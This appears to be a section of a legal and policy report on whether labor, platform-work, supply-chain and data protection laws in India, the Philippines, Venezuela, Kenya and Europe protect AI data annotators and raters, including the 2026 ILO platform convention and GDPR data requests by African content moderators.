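Self-employed workers come under India's Code on Social Security, which recognizes gig and platform workers as people who earn outside a traditional employment relationship. The code requires "aggregators" to help pay for these workers' social security. It defines an aggregator as a digital intermediary or marketplace that connects the buyer of a service with its provider.

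It is debatable whether this covers annotation platforms. A schedule to the code lists ride-hailing, deliveries, professional services, content and media services, and any other platform that provides goods or services. Annotation could fit the last category. A platform such as Outlier could object that it does not connect workers with clients, because its workers get their tasks and pay from the platform and never deal with the client. That objection is risky, because a platform that sets the tasks and the pay looks more like an employer.

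The cost would be small. An aggregator must contribute 1% to 2% of its annual turnover, but no more than 5% of what it pays gig and platform workers. A platform with a turnover of $10 million that pays its workers $1 million would owe $50,000, because 1% to 2% of its turnover is $100,000 to $200,000, which exceeds the cap. For a worker earning $1.50 an hour, the contribution is 7.5 cents an hour, which is unlikely to drive a buyer out of India even though wages in Kenya and the Philippines are close to India's.

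In return, workers could get benefits such as accident insurance, health and maternity cover, and old-age support, but not a minimum wage. Under draft rules the government published at the end of 2025, to qualify, a worker would have to work with one aggregator for at least 90 days a year, or with several for 120 days. Annotators who wait weeks for a task could easily fall short.

Some states have gone further. Rajasthan passed the first state law for platform workers in 2023, and Karnataka, whose capital is the technology center Bengaluru, followed in 2025. Karnataka's law charges platforms a welfare fee of 1% to 5% of each payment to a worker. Platforms must also explain how automated systems affect people's work and, in most cases, give workers 14 days' notice and a written reason before removing them.

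Those last two rules matter more to an annotator than the fee, because they would bar a platform from closing an account overnight over an unexplained quality score. But Karnataka's list of covered services was written with drivers and couriers in mind and does not name data annotation. No Indian authority appears to have applied the national code or a state law to an annotation platform.

### Contracting rules in the Philippines

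Philippine law has fairly strict rules on outsourcing. Under the Labor Code, a company that hires a contractor must pay the contractor's workers if the contractor does not. The code also bans "labor-only contracting", in which a contractor supplies people but has no substantial capital or control of its own, and makes the client the employer in such cases. In 2017 the labor department tightened these rules with an order requiring contractors to register and to have at least five million pesos in capital.

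Within months, the department issued a circular exempting business process outsourcing, where a client hands over a whole process instead of asking for workers, from the order. The Labor Code still applies, so a worker could argue that a particular firm merely supplies labor to its client. But the detailed rules, including registration, do not apply to most firms that do data work.

Philippine courts can rule that workers are employees even if their contracts say they are self-employed. Judges ask who hired the worker, who pays them, who can dismiss them and, most importantly, who controls how the work is done. They may also consider how much the worker depends on the company for a living. In 2022 the Supreme Court used these tests to rule that several riders who delivered for Lazada, an online retailer, were regular employees, although their contracts called them independent contractors.

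An annotator on Remotasks could argue for employee status by pointing to the platform's control over tasks, pay and account access. The platform could reply that annotators choose their own hours and are free to work for its competitors. No court or tribunal appears to have decided such a case.

Under the Philippine corporation code, a worker could in principle sue a foreign company that does business in the country without a license, although the company itself could not bring lawsuits there. The worker would have to show that the company was doing business in the Philippines, which is much the same point that Motaung and Meta are disputing. Even a worker who won might struggle to collect the money from a company with no Philippine assets.

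In 2023, the Philippine House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required clients to give freelancers written contracts and pay them on time, but it did not become law before that Congress ended in 2025. An annotator would learn little about the model from a written contract, but would at least know whom to complain about.

Enforcement is weaker than the law. In 2023, labor inspectors reportedly had no way to monitor people working for foreign platforms, and it is not clear that they have found one since.

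### Labor law in Venezuela

As written, Venezuela's labor law is the most favorable to workers of the four. The 2012 Organic Law of Labor and Workers applies to work done or agreed to in the country. It presumes an employment relationship between anyone who personally provides a service and whoever receives it. It also prohibits companies from using intermediaries to disguise employment and avoid their obligations.

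A Venezuelan who labels images at home could therefore claim to be an employee, and the platform would have to prove otherwise. In Kenya, the worker would have to prove employment. The Venezuelan worker would still need to decide whether the service went to the platform or to its client, and annotators there often don't know who the client is.

Venezuelan data workers who won a labor claim would gain very little from the minimum wage. The government set it at 130 bolivars a month in March 2022, when that was worth about $30. By the end of 2025, inflation had reduced its value to less than a dollar. At the 90 cents an hour that Scale AI reported for Venezuelans on Remotasks, a worker would have earned more than the monthly minimum in little more than an hour. Many people received far more than the minimum wage in state bonuses, but those bonuses did not count as salary.

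Other rights in the statute, such as paid vacations and protection against dismissal, would be more useful. They might have helped when Scale AI closed Remotasks Plus and workers said their last payments never arrived. But no Venezuelan court or inspector is known to have enforced any of these rights against a foreign labeling platform. The platforms had no offices to inspect, paid through foreign digital wallets, and could close an account faster than a court could hear a complaint.

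### Provisions that could affect the feedback itself

Most of these laws concern wages, insurance and dismissal, and earlier experiments give little reason to think such laws would change a model. A few others could change how workers rate and label.

Kenyan safety law offers the clearest route to limiting workers' exposure to harmful material. It lets the responsible minister require medical examinations before, during and after hazardous work, at the employer's expense and without loss of pay. The existing rules list physical hazards but don't cover violent images. Ongaya thought the authorities would need to develop similar standards for digital work, including how often to examine workers and when to move them to other duties.

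Such standards could stop a firm from assigning someone five days of abuse material and then asking them to rate chatbot answers about suicide. If Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right that strain changes what raters prefer, the standards would also change the ratings. However, the penalty is weak. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on medical examinations is 100,000 shillings (about $775), although a court can also impose up to three months in prison.

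Rules on hours and overtime work less directly. Having to pay double for overtime gives an Indian firm a reason to send tired annotators home, but the firm can still set a quota that leaves them no time to read. None of the four countries seems to limit how many items a firm can require a person to label per hour. Such a limit would probably improve preference ratings more than another limit on the working day.

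Clause 11 of the Kenyan bill would require outsourcing companies to provide the "tools, equipment and resources" that employees need to do their work effectively. A union could argue that for raters this includes not just a computer and a headset but also search tools and written criteria, which made a large difference to Skywork's reward model. An inspector might not accept this argument, but the wording could support it. The clause could then affect the models that raters help train, though its drafters are unlikely to have intended that.

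Rights to refuse work are much narrower. Under the Philippines' 2018 workplace safety law, workers may refuse a task without punishment if the labor department determines that they are in imminent danger. India's safety code lets employees report such a danger to the employer and an inspector. These provisions are meant for hazards such as unsafe scaffolding and leaking gas. An annotator might conceivably invoke them over a stream of traumatic videos, but not to avoid applying a definition of hate speech that leaves out an obvious insult.

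Kenya's protection for people who speak out has a similar gap. The Employment Act forbids an employer to dismiss someone for making a complaint or suing, unless the complaint is irresponsible and baseless. Ongaya relied on this when he prohibited retaliation. The Act covers complaints against the employer, but is much less certain to cover a labeler who tells a regulator that a buyer's model gives dangerous answers or shows a journalist the instructions.

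The lawsuits against Meta could make feedback worse. The moderators argue that Meta was their employer because it closely controlled their training, tools and standards. A developer that wants to avoid the same argument has a reason to stop answering raters' questions and leave all contact to the outsourcing firm, and raters would then have to guess more often. Lawmakers could remove that reason by making buyers liable whether or not they supervise the work.

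The Kenyan case that comes closest to regulating what a system does is about hateful posts rather than labor. In December 2022, two Ethiopian researchers and a Kenyan human rights group sued Meta in the High Court, accusing Facebook of spreading such posts during Ethiopia's civil war. In April 2025, the court rejected Meta's argument that it had no jurisdiction. According to Nothias, the plaintiffs want Meta to demote hateful posts, which would change what Facebook's software promotes, and to hire enough moderators who understand the languages and societies involved. The moderators seek neither remedy in their own lawsuits.

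## The 2026 ILO convention and the labor rules of buyers' countries

On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor standards, adopted the first binding treaty on platform work. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports a vote of 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. Each country's government, employer and worker delegates vote separately. The governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against the treaty. The American representative objected to a prescriptive, binding treaty on fast-changing parts of the economy, according to a Reuters story that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces.

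The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (No. 193, 2026) binds only the countries that ratify it. Those countries must then make their own rules for platforms.

### Danger, pay and employment status

Article 5 lets platform workers leave a situation that they reasonably believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger. In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026), a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, argues that this should let online workers stop looking at harmful content. De Stefano reads most of the text in workers' favor, and a platform could reply that watching another violent video is not an imminent danger. The right is still broader than the one in Philippine law, which requires the labor department to determine first that the danger exists.

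Article 10 requires platforms to pay workers what they are owed, in full and on time. Employees must receive the minimum wage, but governments only have to consider extending it to the self-employed, so a self-employed rater could go on earning a few cents a task.

The rule on full payment could still help. In Venezuela, workers lost their account balances when platforms banned them before they reached the withdrawal threshold. A country that ratified the Convention could stop platforms from keeping this money, although a platform might argue that under its terms it owes workers nothing until they reach the threshold.

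A rater's right to a minimum wage therefore depends on employment status, which Article 9 tells governments to decide "mainly" by the facts of the work. Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*, by an adviser to an Indian federation of app-based drivers, counts this wording as a defeat. An earlier draft had "primarily", and employers also won the phrase "among other elements", which could let platforms bring in factors that suit them. The labor lawyer Jeffrey Vogt points out that the Spanish and French versions, which have equal authority, use a word closer to "primarily". This largely answers the objection to "mainly", but not the one to "among other elements".

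### Automated decisions about raters

Articles 13 to 15 come closest to affecting the feedback itself. Before people start work, a platform must tell them whether automated systems evaluate them and how this affects their access to tasks. If an automated decision significantly harms a worker's access to work, the worker can ask for a written explanation. If the decision is to withhold pay or close an account, the worker can also ask for a review, and the platform must ensure "appropriate human involvement".

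Suppose a rater gives an unexpected answer to a hidden check question, the software lowers her score, and she stops getting tasks. At present she may never learn why. If she received an explanation, she could argue that her answer was right, and the platform might find that the question was a bad one. Raters would then face less risk when they honestly disagree with the expected answer.

Labour Review objects that negotiators replaced human review with the vaguer "human involvement" and removed workers' representatives from Article 15. De Stefano and Vogt think "human involvement" must mean involvement by a person with the power to reverse the decision. That is the sensible reading, but the text does not define the phrase. The employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated the article behind closed doors, according to De Stefano, so courts will have little negotiating history to guide them.

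Platforms could also defend themselves with Article 24, which requires governments to protect companies' commercially sensitive information. Derechos Digitales' *New ILO convention recognizes AI as a tool for labor management* (2026) warns that companies could use it to keep their algorithms secret. De Stefano argues in reply that it can't be used to withhold information that workers need to exercise their other rights. The platforms have a fair point about check questions, which stop working once raters know about them. But a platform could still tell a rater that she had failed several checks on toxic language without showing her the questions.

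Article 15 applies only to decisions that an automated system generates, so it would not have covered the 2024 closure of Remotasks in Kenya if a manager made that decision. Workers would have had to rely on Article 17, which prohibits closing accounts on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds, and a company's decision to leave a country is not obviously discriminatory or unlawful.

### Which country's law applies, and to which company

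A Kenyan rater's contract may name a foreign law and a foreign court. Article 19 provides that the law of the place of work should "preferably" govern, unless national law or a treaty provides otherwise, "taking into account the contractual arrangements". Labour Review reports that an earlier version did not include the word "preferably", and warns that platforms will now use contracts to avoid local law.

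De Stefano's answer relies on Article 21, which promises workers easy access to fair and effective dispute resolution. A worker with a $50 claim has no such access if her contract makes her sue in California, so that term should not be enforced. The argument is persuasive, but a judge could read "preferably" as permission to respect the contract. The Convention allows a host country to avoid the problem by passing a law that applies its own rules to everyone who works there and gives its courts jurisdiction over their disputes.

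Governments that ratify the Convention must also divide responsibilities between platforms and intermediaries, including which company answers for a late payment or a closed account. This could help people who reach Microsoft's rating system, UHRS, through another company such as Clickworker. Labour Review calls it regrettable that unions failed to get stronger liability for intermediaries, and the Convention leaves each government free to assign most duties to the intermediary. Kenya could ratify the Convention and still make outsourcing firms responsible instead of buyers, as its Business Laws bill might.

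Article 2 allows a government to exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers where there are substantial special problems. The government must consult employers and workers, give the ILO its reasons and, where practicable, extend coverage later. A government worried about losing annotation jobs might try to exclude online work, but it would be hard to describe all online work as a limited category.

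### A platform rater and an outsourcing firm's employee

One person in Nairobi might rate chatbot answers at home through a labor platform that treats her as self-employed, while another might label video in the office of an outsourcing firm that employs her.

The Convention plainly covers raters who work from home. Article 1 defines a digital labor platform as a person or company that uses digital technology and automated decision-making to organize or facilitate paid work at a client's request. A platform worker is anyone who does that work, "regardless of their classification of status in employment". Human Rights Watch names data labeling and content moderation as examples of such work. De Stefano would exclude a site that only displays job advertisements, but a platform that assigns tasks, scores answers and sends payments does much more.

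The office employee's position is less certain, because somebody in the chain has to be a platform. There are three ways this could happen:

- Her employer could be the platform. If its software assigns videos and scores her labels, it arguably organizes paid work through automated systems at a client's request. But the same argument would cover many call centers, and a court may doubt that governments meant to go so far.
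- The client could be the platform. In the Kenyan moderation case, a worker swore that Meta controlled the software and standards of work. If Meta's systems also assigned the tasks, it might fit the definition, with the outsourcing firm as an intermediary. Meta could object that it was the customer, not a platform serving one.
- Her employer could supply staff to a separate labor platform. The firm would then fit the definition of an intermediary, which includes companies in a subcontracting chain between a platform and its workers.

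The last case is the strongest, but it would leave out an employee whose firm receives videos from a client and distributes them by hand. Two researchers writing in The Wire similarly argue that rules for platforms can solve only part of the problem in India, because data work there runs through both platforms and outsourcing firms.

National law already gives an employee a minimum wage and protection against unfair dismissal. Coverage would also let her challenge an automated quality score and require her government to decide what the client owed her. An annotation employer could avoid doubts about whether it is covered by promising the same explanations and reviews in a collective agreement.

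### Ratification and the four host countries

The Convention takes effect 12 months after two countries have ratified it, and for each later country, 12 months after that country ratifies it. No country appears to have ratified it by early December 2026, so it cannot bind any country before December 2027. In September, unions in Mauritius were still lobbying their labor minister, according to BWI's *Mauritius*.

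According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, governments must submit the Convention to their competent national authorities within 12 months of its adoption. Those authorities can decline to ratify it. MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, expect dozens of countries to ratify, including many in Europe. Two European ratifications would bring the treaty into force but would give raters in Nairobi or Manila no new rights.

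**The Philippines** looks the most likely of the four to ratify. A Filipino, Benedicto Ernesto Bitonio Jr., chaired the committee that negotiated the text in 2025, according to the cooperative organization CICOPA. The government went to the 2026 conference seeking stronger protection for platform workers (Boton, 2026, *Philippines joins labor conference in Geneva*). The country's largest labor federation wants immediate ratification (Manila Times, 2026), and so does a network of outsourcing employees (Ecaldre, 2026, *Labor group urges PHL ratification of ILO convention*).

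In July, Labor Secretary Francis Tolentino asked platforms for position papers on the "proposed ratification". SunStar's *DOLE, digital platforms address evolving needs of workers* (2026) refers to ratification as if it had already happened, but his request suggests that it had not. The platforms warned against a single set of rules for different businesses. Tolentino spoke mainly about delivery riders, so even a government that ratifies may give little thought to people who rate chatbots.

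**Kenya** has active campaigners but no clear government position. Its Data Labelers Association joined other African groups in demanding a binding treaty, according to HapaKenya's *Kenyan gig workers demand Global protections at Geneva ILO Summit* (2026). RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes cooperatives, does not list Kenya among the governments that opposed the Convention or abstained, but Kenya may have been absent rather than in favor. Past practice suggests ratification would be slow. In May 2025, President Ruto was still promising to ratify ILO conventions from 2011 and 2019, according to Etyang's *Ruto* (2025).

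**India's** government abstained, while the country's employer and worker delegates voted in favor. The government had argued that countries need room to develop their own rules and that early international commitments could constrain a changing industry, according to Policy Circle's *ILO gig-work convention exposes gaps in India's labour laws*. It had already opposed binding standards in 2025, as Human Rights Watch's *ILO commits to global standards on Gig work* (2025) shows. Some Indian workers think the treaty is too weak. Counterview's *Warning, not a victory* (2026) quotes a gig workers' union that calls it a "compromised text" that leaves platforms with too much power.

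**Venezuela** is also missing from RIPESS's list, and its government does not appear to have announced a position. Its labor law already presumes an employment relationship, so ratification would change its written law less than it would change Kenya's.

### When a shared minimum would discourage relocation

A host country that raises labor costs is less likely to lose work if its rivals raise theirs too. The Convention could coordinate such increases, but it would do little to coordinate pay because it sets no wage. Kenya and the Philippines could both comply and still have different minimum wages, and neither would have to apply its minimum wage to self-employed raters. Employment status could make a larger difference. If both countries found that raters were employees, platforms would owe them the local minimum wage, but India could stay cheaper by continuing to treat its raters as self-employed.

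Explanations and reviews would cost far less. If a review takes $3 of a supervisor's time and one rater in ten asks for one each month, reviews would cost the platform 30 cents per rater per month. For raters who work 100 hours a month, that is 0.3 cents an hour. A buyer would be unlikely to leave Kenya over that, so Kenya could introduce these rights without waiting for its rivals. The rights are also more likely than a pay rise to change how freely raters disagree.

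Joint ratification matters more for expensive changes, and it works only if governments enforce those changes. If the Philippines ratified and inspected platforms while Kenya ratified and did nothing more, Kenya would be as cheap for buyers as before. RIPESS expects uneven ratification to push large companies either to raise standards everywhere or to seek out countries with weak rules. Seeking out such countries is easier with data work than with taxis, because a taxi driver has to be where the passengers are.

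The ILO cannot directly enforce a government's duties under the convention, but member states can file complaints that lead to investigations, according to The Nation Thailand. Vogt expects the ILO's expert committee to fill gaps in the convention's text over time. Neither the complaints nor the committee's work will recover a rater's lost account balance.

Countries can also adopt the same rules without ratifying the convention. Policy Circle notes that the Indian states of Karnataka, Telangana, Bihar and Jharkhand already require some disclosure about automated management. If India enforced such rules for annotators, companies would have less reason to move work there to avoid a Kenyan law, even if India never ratified. But the states wrote their rules mostly with drivers in mind. Jharkhand bases minimum pay on a task's time and distance, which makes little sense for someone labeling images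 at home.

### Laws that follow the buyer

A buyer can escape a host country's law by moving the work, but it must still meet any duties its own country imposes. European governments have the most developed laws imposing such duties.

| Law | Does it reach data workers outside Europe? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | No, only work done in the EU | National laws due by December 2, 2026 |
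| EU due diligence directive | Yes, through very large buyers' supply chains | Cut back, with companies' duties starting in July 2029 |
| French duty of vigilance law | Yes, through large French companies | In force since 2017 |
| German supply chain act | Yes, mainly at direct suppliers | In force since 2023, with a replacement planned |
| Norwegian Transparency Act | Yes, through larger companies active in Norway | In force since 2022 |

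The EU Platform Work Directive is stronger than Convention No. 193 in two respects. When the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone, the law presumes employment unless the platform disproves it. A human must also make any decision to suspend or close an account, whether or not the worker asks for a review. But these rules protect only people working in the EU, so they don't cover someone in Nairobi who rents a Spanish resident's account.

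The directive might still affect other raters indirectly. A platform could find it simpler to use the same review system everywhere. It could also respond to higher European costs by sending more work to Kenya or the Philippines, at least for tasks that do not require European knowledge.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive reaches much further. It requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains and prevent or end them. The rights include safe working conditions, a living wage for employees and an adequate living income for the self-employed. Annotation should count as part of the supply chain, because the directive covers work that helps develop a product or service.

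The EU narrowed the directive before any company had to comply. It now applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. It covers a foreign company if its turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft easily exceed that threshold, but a smaller AI developer may not. The EU also dropped its common rule on civil liability, so whether a Kenyan labeler can sue will depend on each member state's law.

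France already allows such lawsuits. Its 2017 law applies to companies based in France with at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide. They must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses at their subsidiaries and regular suppliers. Teleperformance, the French owner of Majorel, is large enough to be covered. A worker at one of its African offices could therefore try to hold the parent company responsible in France, but could not use the law against Meta, the client.

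Germany's act covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country, such as a carmaker that buys labeled street images. A company must check its direct suppliers, and its indirect suppliers when it has evidence of abuse. A regulator enforces the act, but workers get no new right to damages under it. The government has moved to drop the annual reports and reserve fines for serious violations, and it plans to replace the act with a law based on the weakened EU directive.

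The act treats leaving a supplier as a last resort. If it had been in force in 2022, Lufthansa would have had a reason to press Sama for improvements before its subsidiary zeroG stopped using Sama. But the act does not forbid leaving, and a buyer can always cite commercial reasons for doing so.

Norway's act could help a union find out who buys its members' work. Anyone can ask a covered company in writing how it deals with actual and possible abuses in its supply chain, and the company normally has three weeks to reply. The act applies to larger foreign companies that sell in Norway and owe tax there, so some technology companies may not be covered because of how they organize their sales.

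The largest gap is in the United States, where most of the buyers in the Kenyan cases are based. It has no general law that requires companies to check working conditions at foreign suppliers. It bans imports of goods made with forced labor, but customs officers cannot stop preference ratings, which are sent as digital files.

None of these laws regulates labeling instructions, but the EU directive and the German act cover purchasing practices, including prices and deadlines that contribute to abuse. A regulator could treat a contract that gives raters 90 seconds for a difficult item as a harmful practice and press the buyer to pay for more time. Raters would then have more time to read wherever the buyer sent the work. The regulator would first have to find the harm to workers serious enough, because bad ratings alone would not be a human rights abuse.

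## Data protection law and what workers and regulators have done with it

Whether labor law helps a data worker usually depends on who employs her. This matters much less under data protection law, which applies to anyone who handles information about an identifiable person. A regulator can use it to protect the people who appear in the videos and conversations that workers label, and may stop the labeling to do so. Workers can use it to obtain the records that companies keep about them, which might show how a buyer judges their answers.

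### Kenya's investigation of Meta's smart glasses

On March 6, 2026, the Oversight Lab asked Kenya's data commissioner to investigate footage from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses that Sama's staff in Nairobi had been labeling. The petition relied on sections 8 and 9 of the *Data Protection Act* (Kenya Law, 2019), according to *The Oversight Lab has Lodged a Request to The ODPC*, a post by the Kenyan bloggers' association BAKE. These sections let the commissioner investigate complaints and open her own cases. Techweez (2026) reported that the group wanted to know whether people in the footage had agreed to let Meta train AI on their images, voices and private conversations. The group also complained about harm to the labelers, but the Act gives the commissioner no power over pay or trauma.

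The commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, replied on March 31. Nation reports that she had already begun an investigation on her own initiative, and The Standard reports that her office promised to publish the findings. Her choice of procedure may explain the slow progress. The Act requires the office to conclude a complaint within 90 days, which would have meant early June, but sets no such deadline for an investigation the commissioner starts herself.

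Kassait does not appear to have published any findings by early December. Her six-year term is ending, and the Act does not allow a second. In November the president nominated Lydia Chelagat to succeed her, subject to vetting by the National Assembly (Ngugi, 2026, *Lydia Chelagat Nominated as Kenya’s Data Commissioner to Succeed Immaculate Kassait*).

The Act gives the commissioner five powers that could matter here:

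- She can order people to produce documents or answer questions under oath.
- With a warrant, she can search a company's premises.
- She can order a company to correct a violation, but must give it at least 21 days.
- She can ban, suspend or set conditions on a transfer of personal data out of Kenya.
- She can fine a company up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower.

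Because the lower figure applies, no company can be fined more than $39,000, a negligible amount for Meta. An order to stop labeling would matter more, but the Act doesn't make it easy to impose one on Meta. The Act covered Sama because Sama was established in Kenya and processed personal data there, but it covers companies established elsewhere only when the data concerns people located in Kenya. If a wearer in Stockholm filmed a guest undressing, the commissioner could act against Sama, but Meta could argue that it was outside her authority.

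The commissioner's power over transfers has a similar gap, since it can block only data leaving Kenya and the footage came in from abroad. A clip that shows someone's face is still personal data when Sama sends it back labeled, but a bare list of labels such as "kitchen" and "plate" probably isn't.

Sama announced its layoffs 16 days after Kassait's letter, so even an order issued on the day of the letter would not yet have required the company to do anything. Because Sama is now in liquidation, an order about footage of foreigners might have no company to bind.

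It is also doubtful that the commissioner can order compensation for the people in the footage. In November, the High Court set aside an award of 1.25 million shillings (about $9,700) against a clinic over a security camera because the commissioner had not given the clinic a proper hearing. Rijo (2026), in *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*, reports that the judge also found that the Act does not expressly empower the commissioner to decide damages. The court left the order about the camera in place, so the commissioner's power to stop a practice looks more secure than any power to make a company pay its victims.

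In 2023 Kenya's government suspended Worldcoin, a foreign project that gave people cryptocurrency for letting it scan their eyes, and in 2025 the High Court ordered it to delete the scans it had taken in Kenya. Mercy Mutemi, director of the Oversight Lab, compares Meta's glasses to that case. But Worldcoin had to be in Kenya to scan Kenyans' eyes, whereas Meta can send video of a Swedish bedroom to any country for labeling.

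European regulators can do more about the footage itself. In September, Hamburg's regulator found that Meta could not rely on consent or "legitimate interest" to train AI on bystanders' data, according to *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (Rijo, 2026). Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), legitimate interest lets a company use someone's data without asking if its reasons outweigh that person's interests. In October, the EU's data protection board said that makers of smart glasses can't leave their legal duties to the wearers (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*).

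If regulators enforced the Hamburg view, Meta would have to remove bystanders from its training footage or stop using the footage, whichever country the labelers worked in. But EU governments are backing amendments that would explicitly recognize legitimate interest as a basis for training AI, according to *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026).

### Exemptions for outsourced data in India and the Philippines

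Kenya's Act has no exemption for foreigners' data that a local firm processes for a foreign client. India and the Philippines, which have much larger outsourcing industries, both have one.

| Country | Does the law protect foreigners whose data a local firm labels? | Can workers ask for data held about them? |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Yes, against the local firm | Yes |
| India | Little beyond security, once the law takes effect in May 2027 | From May 2027, but possibly not from employers |
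| Philippines | Little beyond security, if the client collected the data lawfully abroad | Yes |
| Venezuela | No general data protection statute | Under the constitution |

Section 17 of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 exempts Indian companies from most of the Act's duties when they process data about people outside India under a contract with a foreign client. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a guide for foreign companies, notes the exemption's importance to the outsourcing industry. According to the text in DPDP Wiki's *Section 17*, the companies must still protect the data with reasonable security and take responsibility for their contractors. They do not need consent from the people the data describes, and those people cannot ask them to show, correct or delete it. The exemption also removes the government's power to restrict transfers of this data to particular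 countries, the kind of power that Kenya's commissioner could use.

If Meta sent the same Swedish footage to a firm in Karur, an Indian regulator could ask whether the firm's computers were secure but not whether the people in the footage had consented. The exemption does not cover data about people in India, so the Act will protect the freelancers who film their own household chores for Objectways.

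Section 4 of the Philippines' Data Privacy Act of 2012 exempts information that a company "originally collected from residents of foreign jurisdictions", but only if the company followed those jurisdictions' laws in collecting it. Under the implementing rules, the company has to prove what the foreign law is, and it must keep the data secure even if the exemption applies.

A buyer that broke the law when it collected the data therefore loses the exemption. If a court upheld the Hamburg regulator's view, a Filipino labeler or privacy group could argue that Philippine law covers the bystander footage. Meta could reply that recording the footage was lawful even if training on it was not, and that the section refers only to collection. Even so, this argument is a better basis for a challenge than anything in the Indian law.

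### The US rule on bulk data and Venezuela

The United States can block some annotation work by regulating the companies that buy it. Since April 8, 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted deals that give people in six "countries of concern" access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The six are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule treats any foreign national who lives mainly in one of them as a "covered person", and it counts a self-employed annotator as a vendor.

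It applies once a collection of data passes a set size:

| Data about Americans | More than | Annotation work it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people | Checking voices or faces for an identification system |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices | Labeling phone or car records that include coordinates |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people | Labeling medical scans or bank statements |
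| Linked names, contact details and device numbers | 100,000 people | Sorting customer records |

The rule permits these annotation contracts if the American company follows security requirements that keep the annotator from seeing data that anyone could link to a person. The Venezuelan annotator might still be able to outline tumors in scans without names, but not check whether two recordings have the same speaker.

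Most of the work Venezuelans are known to have done falls outside the rule. A face in a street photograph is not a biometric identifier unless somebody has enrolled it in a recognition system, and rating two invented chatbot answers reveals nothing about an American. Real users' conversations are riskier because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a cautious company may stop hiring in Venezuela. But the decline in tasks that Venezuelan workers describe began before the rule took effect, and there is no sign that the rule caused it.

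Venezuelan citizenship alone does not make Oskarina Fuentes, who works from Medellín, a covered person. A Venezuelan who stays in Caracas is covered, and would still be even if Venezuela improved its labor or privacy law.

Venezuela still appears to be on the list. Its relations with Washington changed after US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, but lifting sanctions would not change this rule. The attorney general would have to amend it, with the agreement of the secretaries of state and commerce.

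### African moderators' requests under European law

For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) helped five former moderators use the GDPR to find out what data their employers held about them. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. Three of the moderators had worked for Teleperformance in Kenya. The other two, whom the study lists under Nigeria, had worked for Sama.

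The requests depended on a link to Europe. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris, and Sama had an office in the Netherlands. The GDPR covers data that a company processes "in the context of the activities" of a European office, even if the processing happens elsewhere. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that any flow of personal data into or out of the EU is enough for the GDPR to apply. The regulation's rules on scope offer little support for this, so the companies' European offices are the better argument. Sama could still say that its Dutch office had nothing to do with personnel files in Nairobi.

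The workers first asked each company to confirm that it held data about them, then requested specific records, and followed up as many as three times. The exchange lasted from November 2024 to March 2025. Both companies initially refused, arguing that Kenyan law applied, but later sent part of what the workers had asked for. The study shows that workers can obtain records this way, but no regulator or court ruled on whether the companies had to comply.

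Teleperformance made workers use an online form that did not accept replies, and at one point sent a broken link. It answered one worker's first request with its general policy on keeping records. It later sent all three workers a link to their payslips, but two no longer had passwords and the third could not download them. Sama was more helpful. It returned four folders for each person, though the contents differed and Sama did not explain why.

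In the end, four of the five received an employment contract or a letter of appointment, and the two from Sama also received their confidentiality agreements. The papers support what moderators had said in interviews:

- Teleperformance called one moderator a "Swahili customer representative". She or he had expected to translate text.
- One Sama worker had two one-year renewals, then one for a single week, then one for three months.
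- Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% of salary for meeting targets that the contracts did not define.
- Sama's description of one moderator's duties never used the words "content moderation" or mentioned disturbing material, although it required a close knowledge of local politics and society.

The confidentiality agreements covered information about employees and nearly anything about the company's operations, which could include hours and performance standards. They lasted five years after the job ended and let Sama ask a court to silence a worker. The first copy Sama sent to one of the two lacked the page that a worker deciding whether to talk to a union would most want to read. That page contained eight of the 17 clauses, including the five-year term and the threat of a court order.

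Five people who had already spoken publicly cannot represent the workforce, and the researchers do not claim they do. The company wrote the contracts, so it can hardly dispute their wording as it could dispute survey answers. A labor lawyer could use the contracts to show how closely an employer controlled its staff, or that it never warned them about the material.

Kenya's Data Protection Act also gives everyone a right to see the personal data a company holds about them, whether or not the company has a European office. When Sama and Teleperformance insisted on Kenyan law, the workers could have made a request under the Act. Europe's larger fines may explain why they didn't rely on it. A company that ignores a GDPR request risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

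### Whether requests could reveal instructions and scores

Nobody in the study obtained a labeling guide, and quality scores were almost as hard to get. Sama removed a performance rating from one worker's file. Another worker's salary letter listed a rating of 0 and a raise of 1,400 shillings (about $11), with no explanation of either. Teleperformance said it had deleted appraisals and training records after workers left, citing retention limits of 12 or 20 months. Current employees would therefore have a better chance of getting these records, but they also risk more by asking.

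In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, but that the questions were not. The ruling suggests that a rater could insist on getting her own ratings, her score and a reviewer's remarks, but not the buyer's instructions, which, like exam questions, are the same for everybody and reveal nothing about her.

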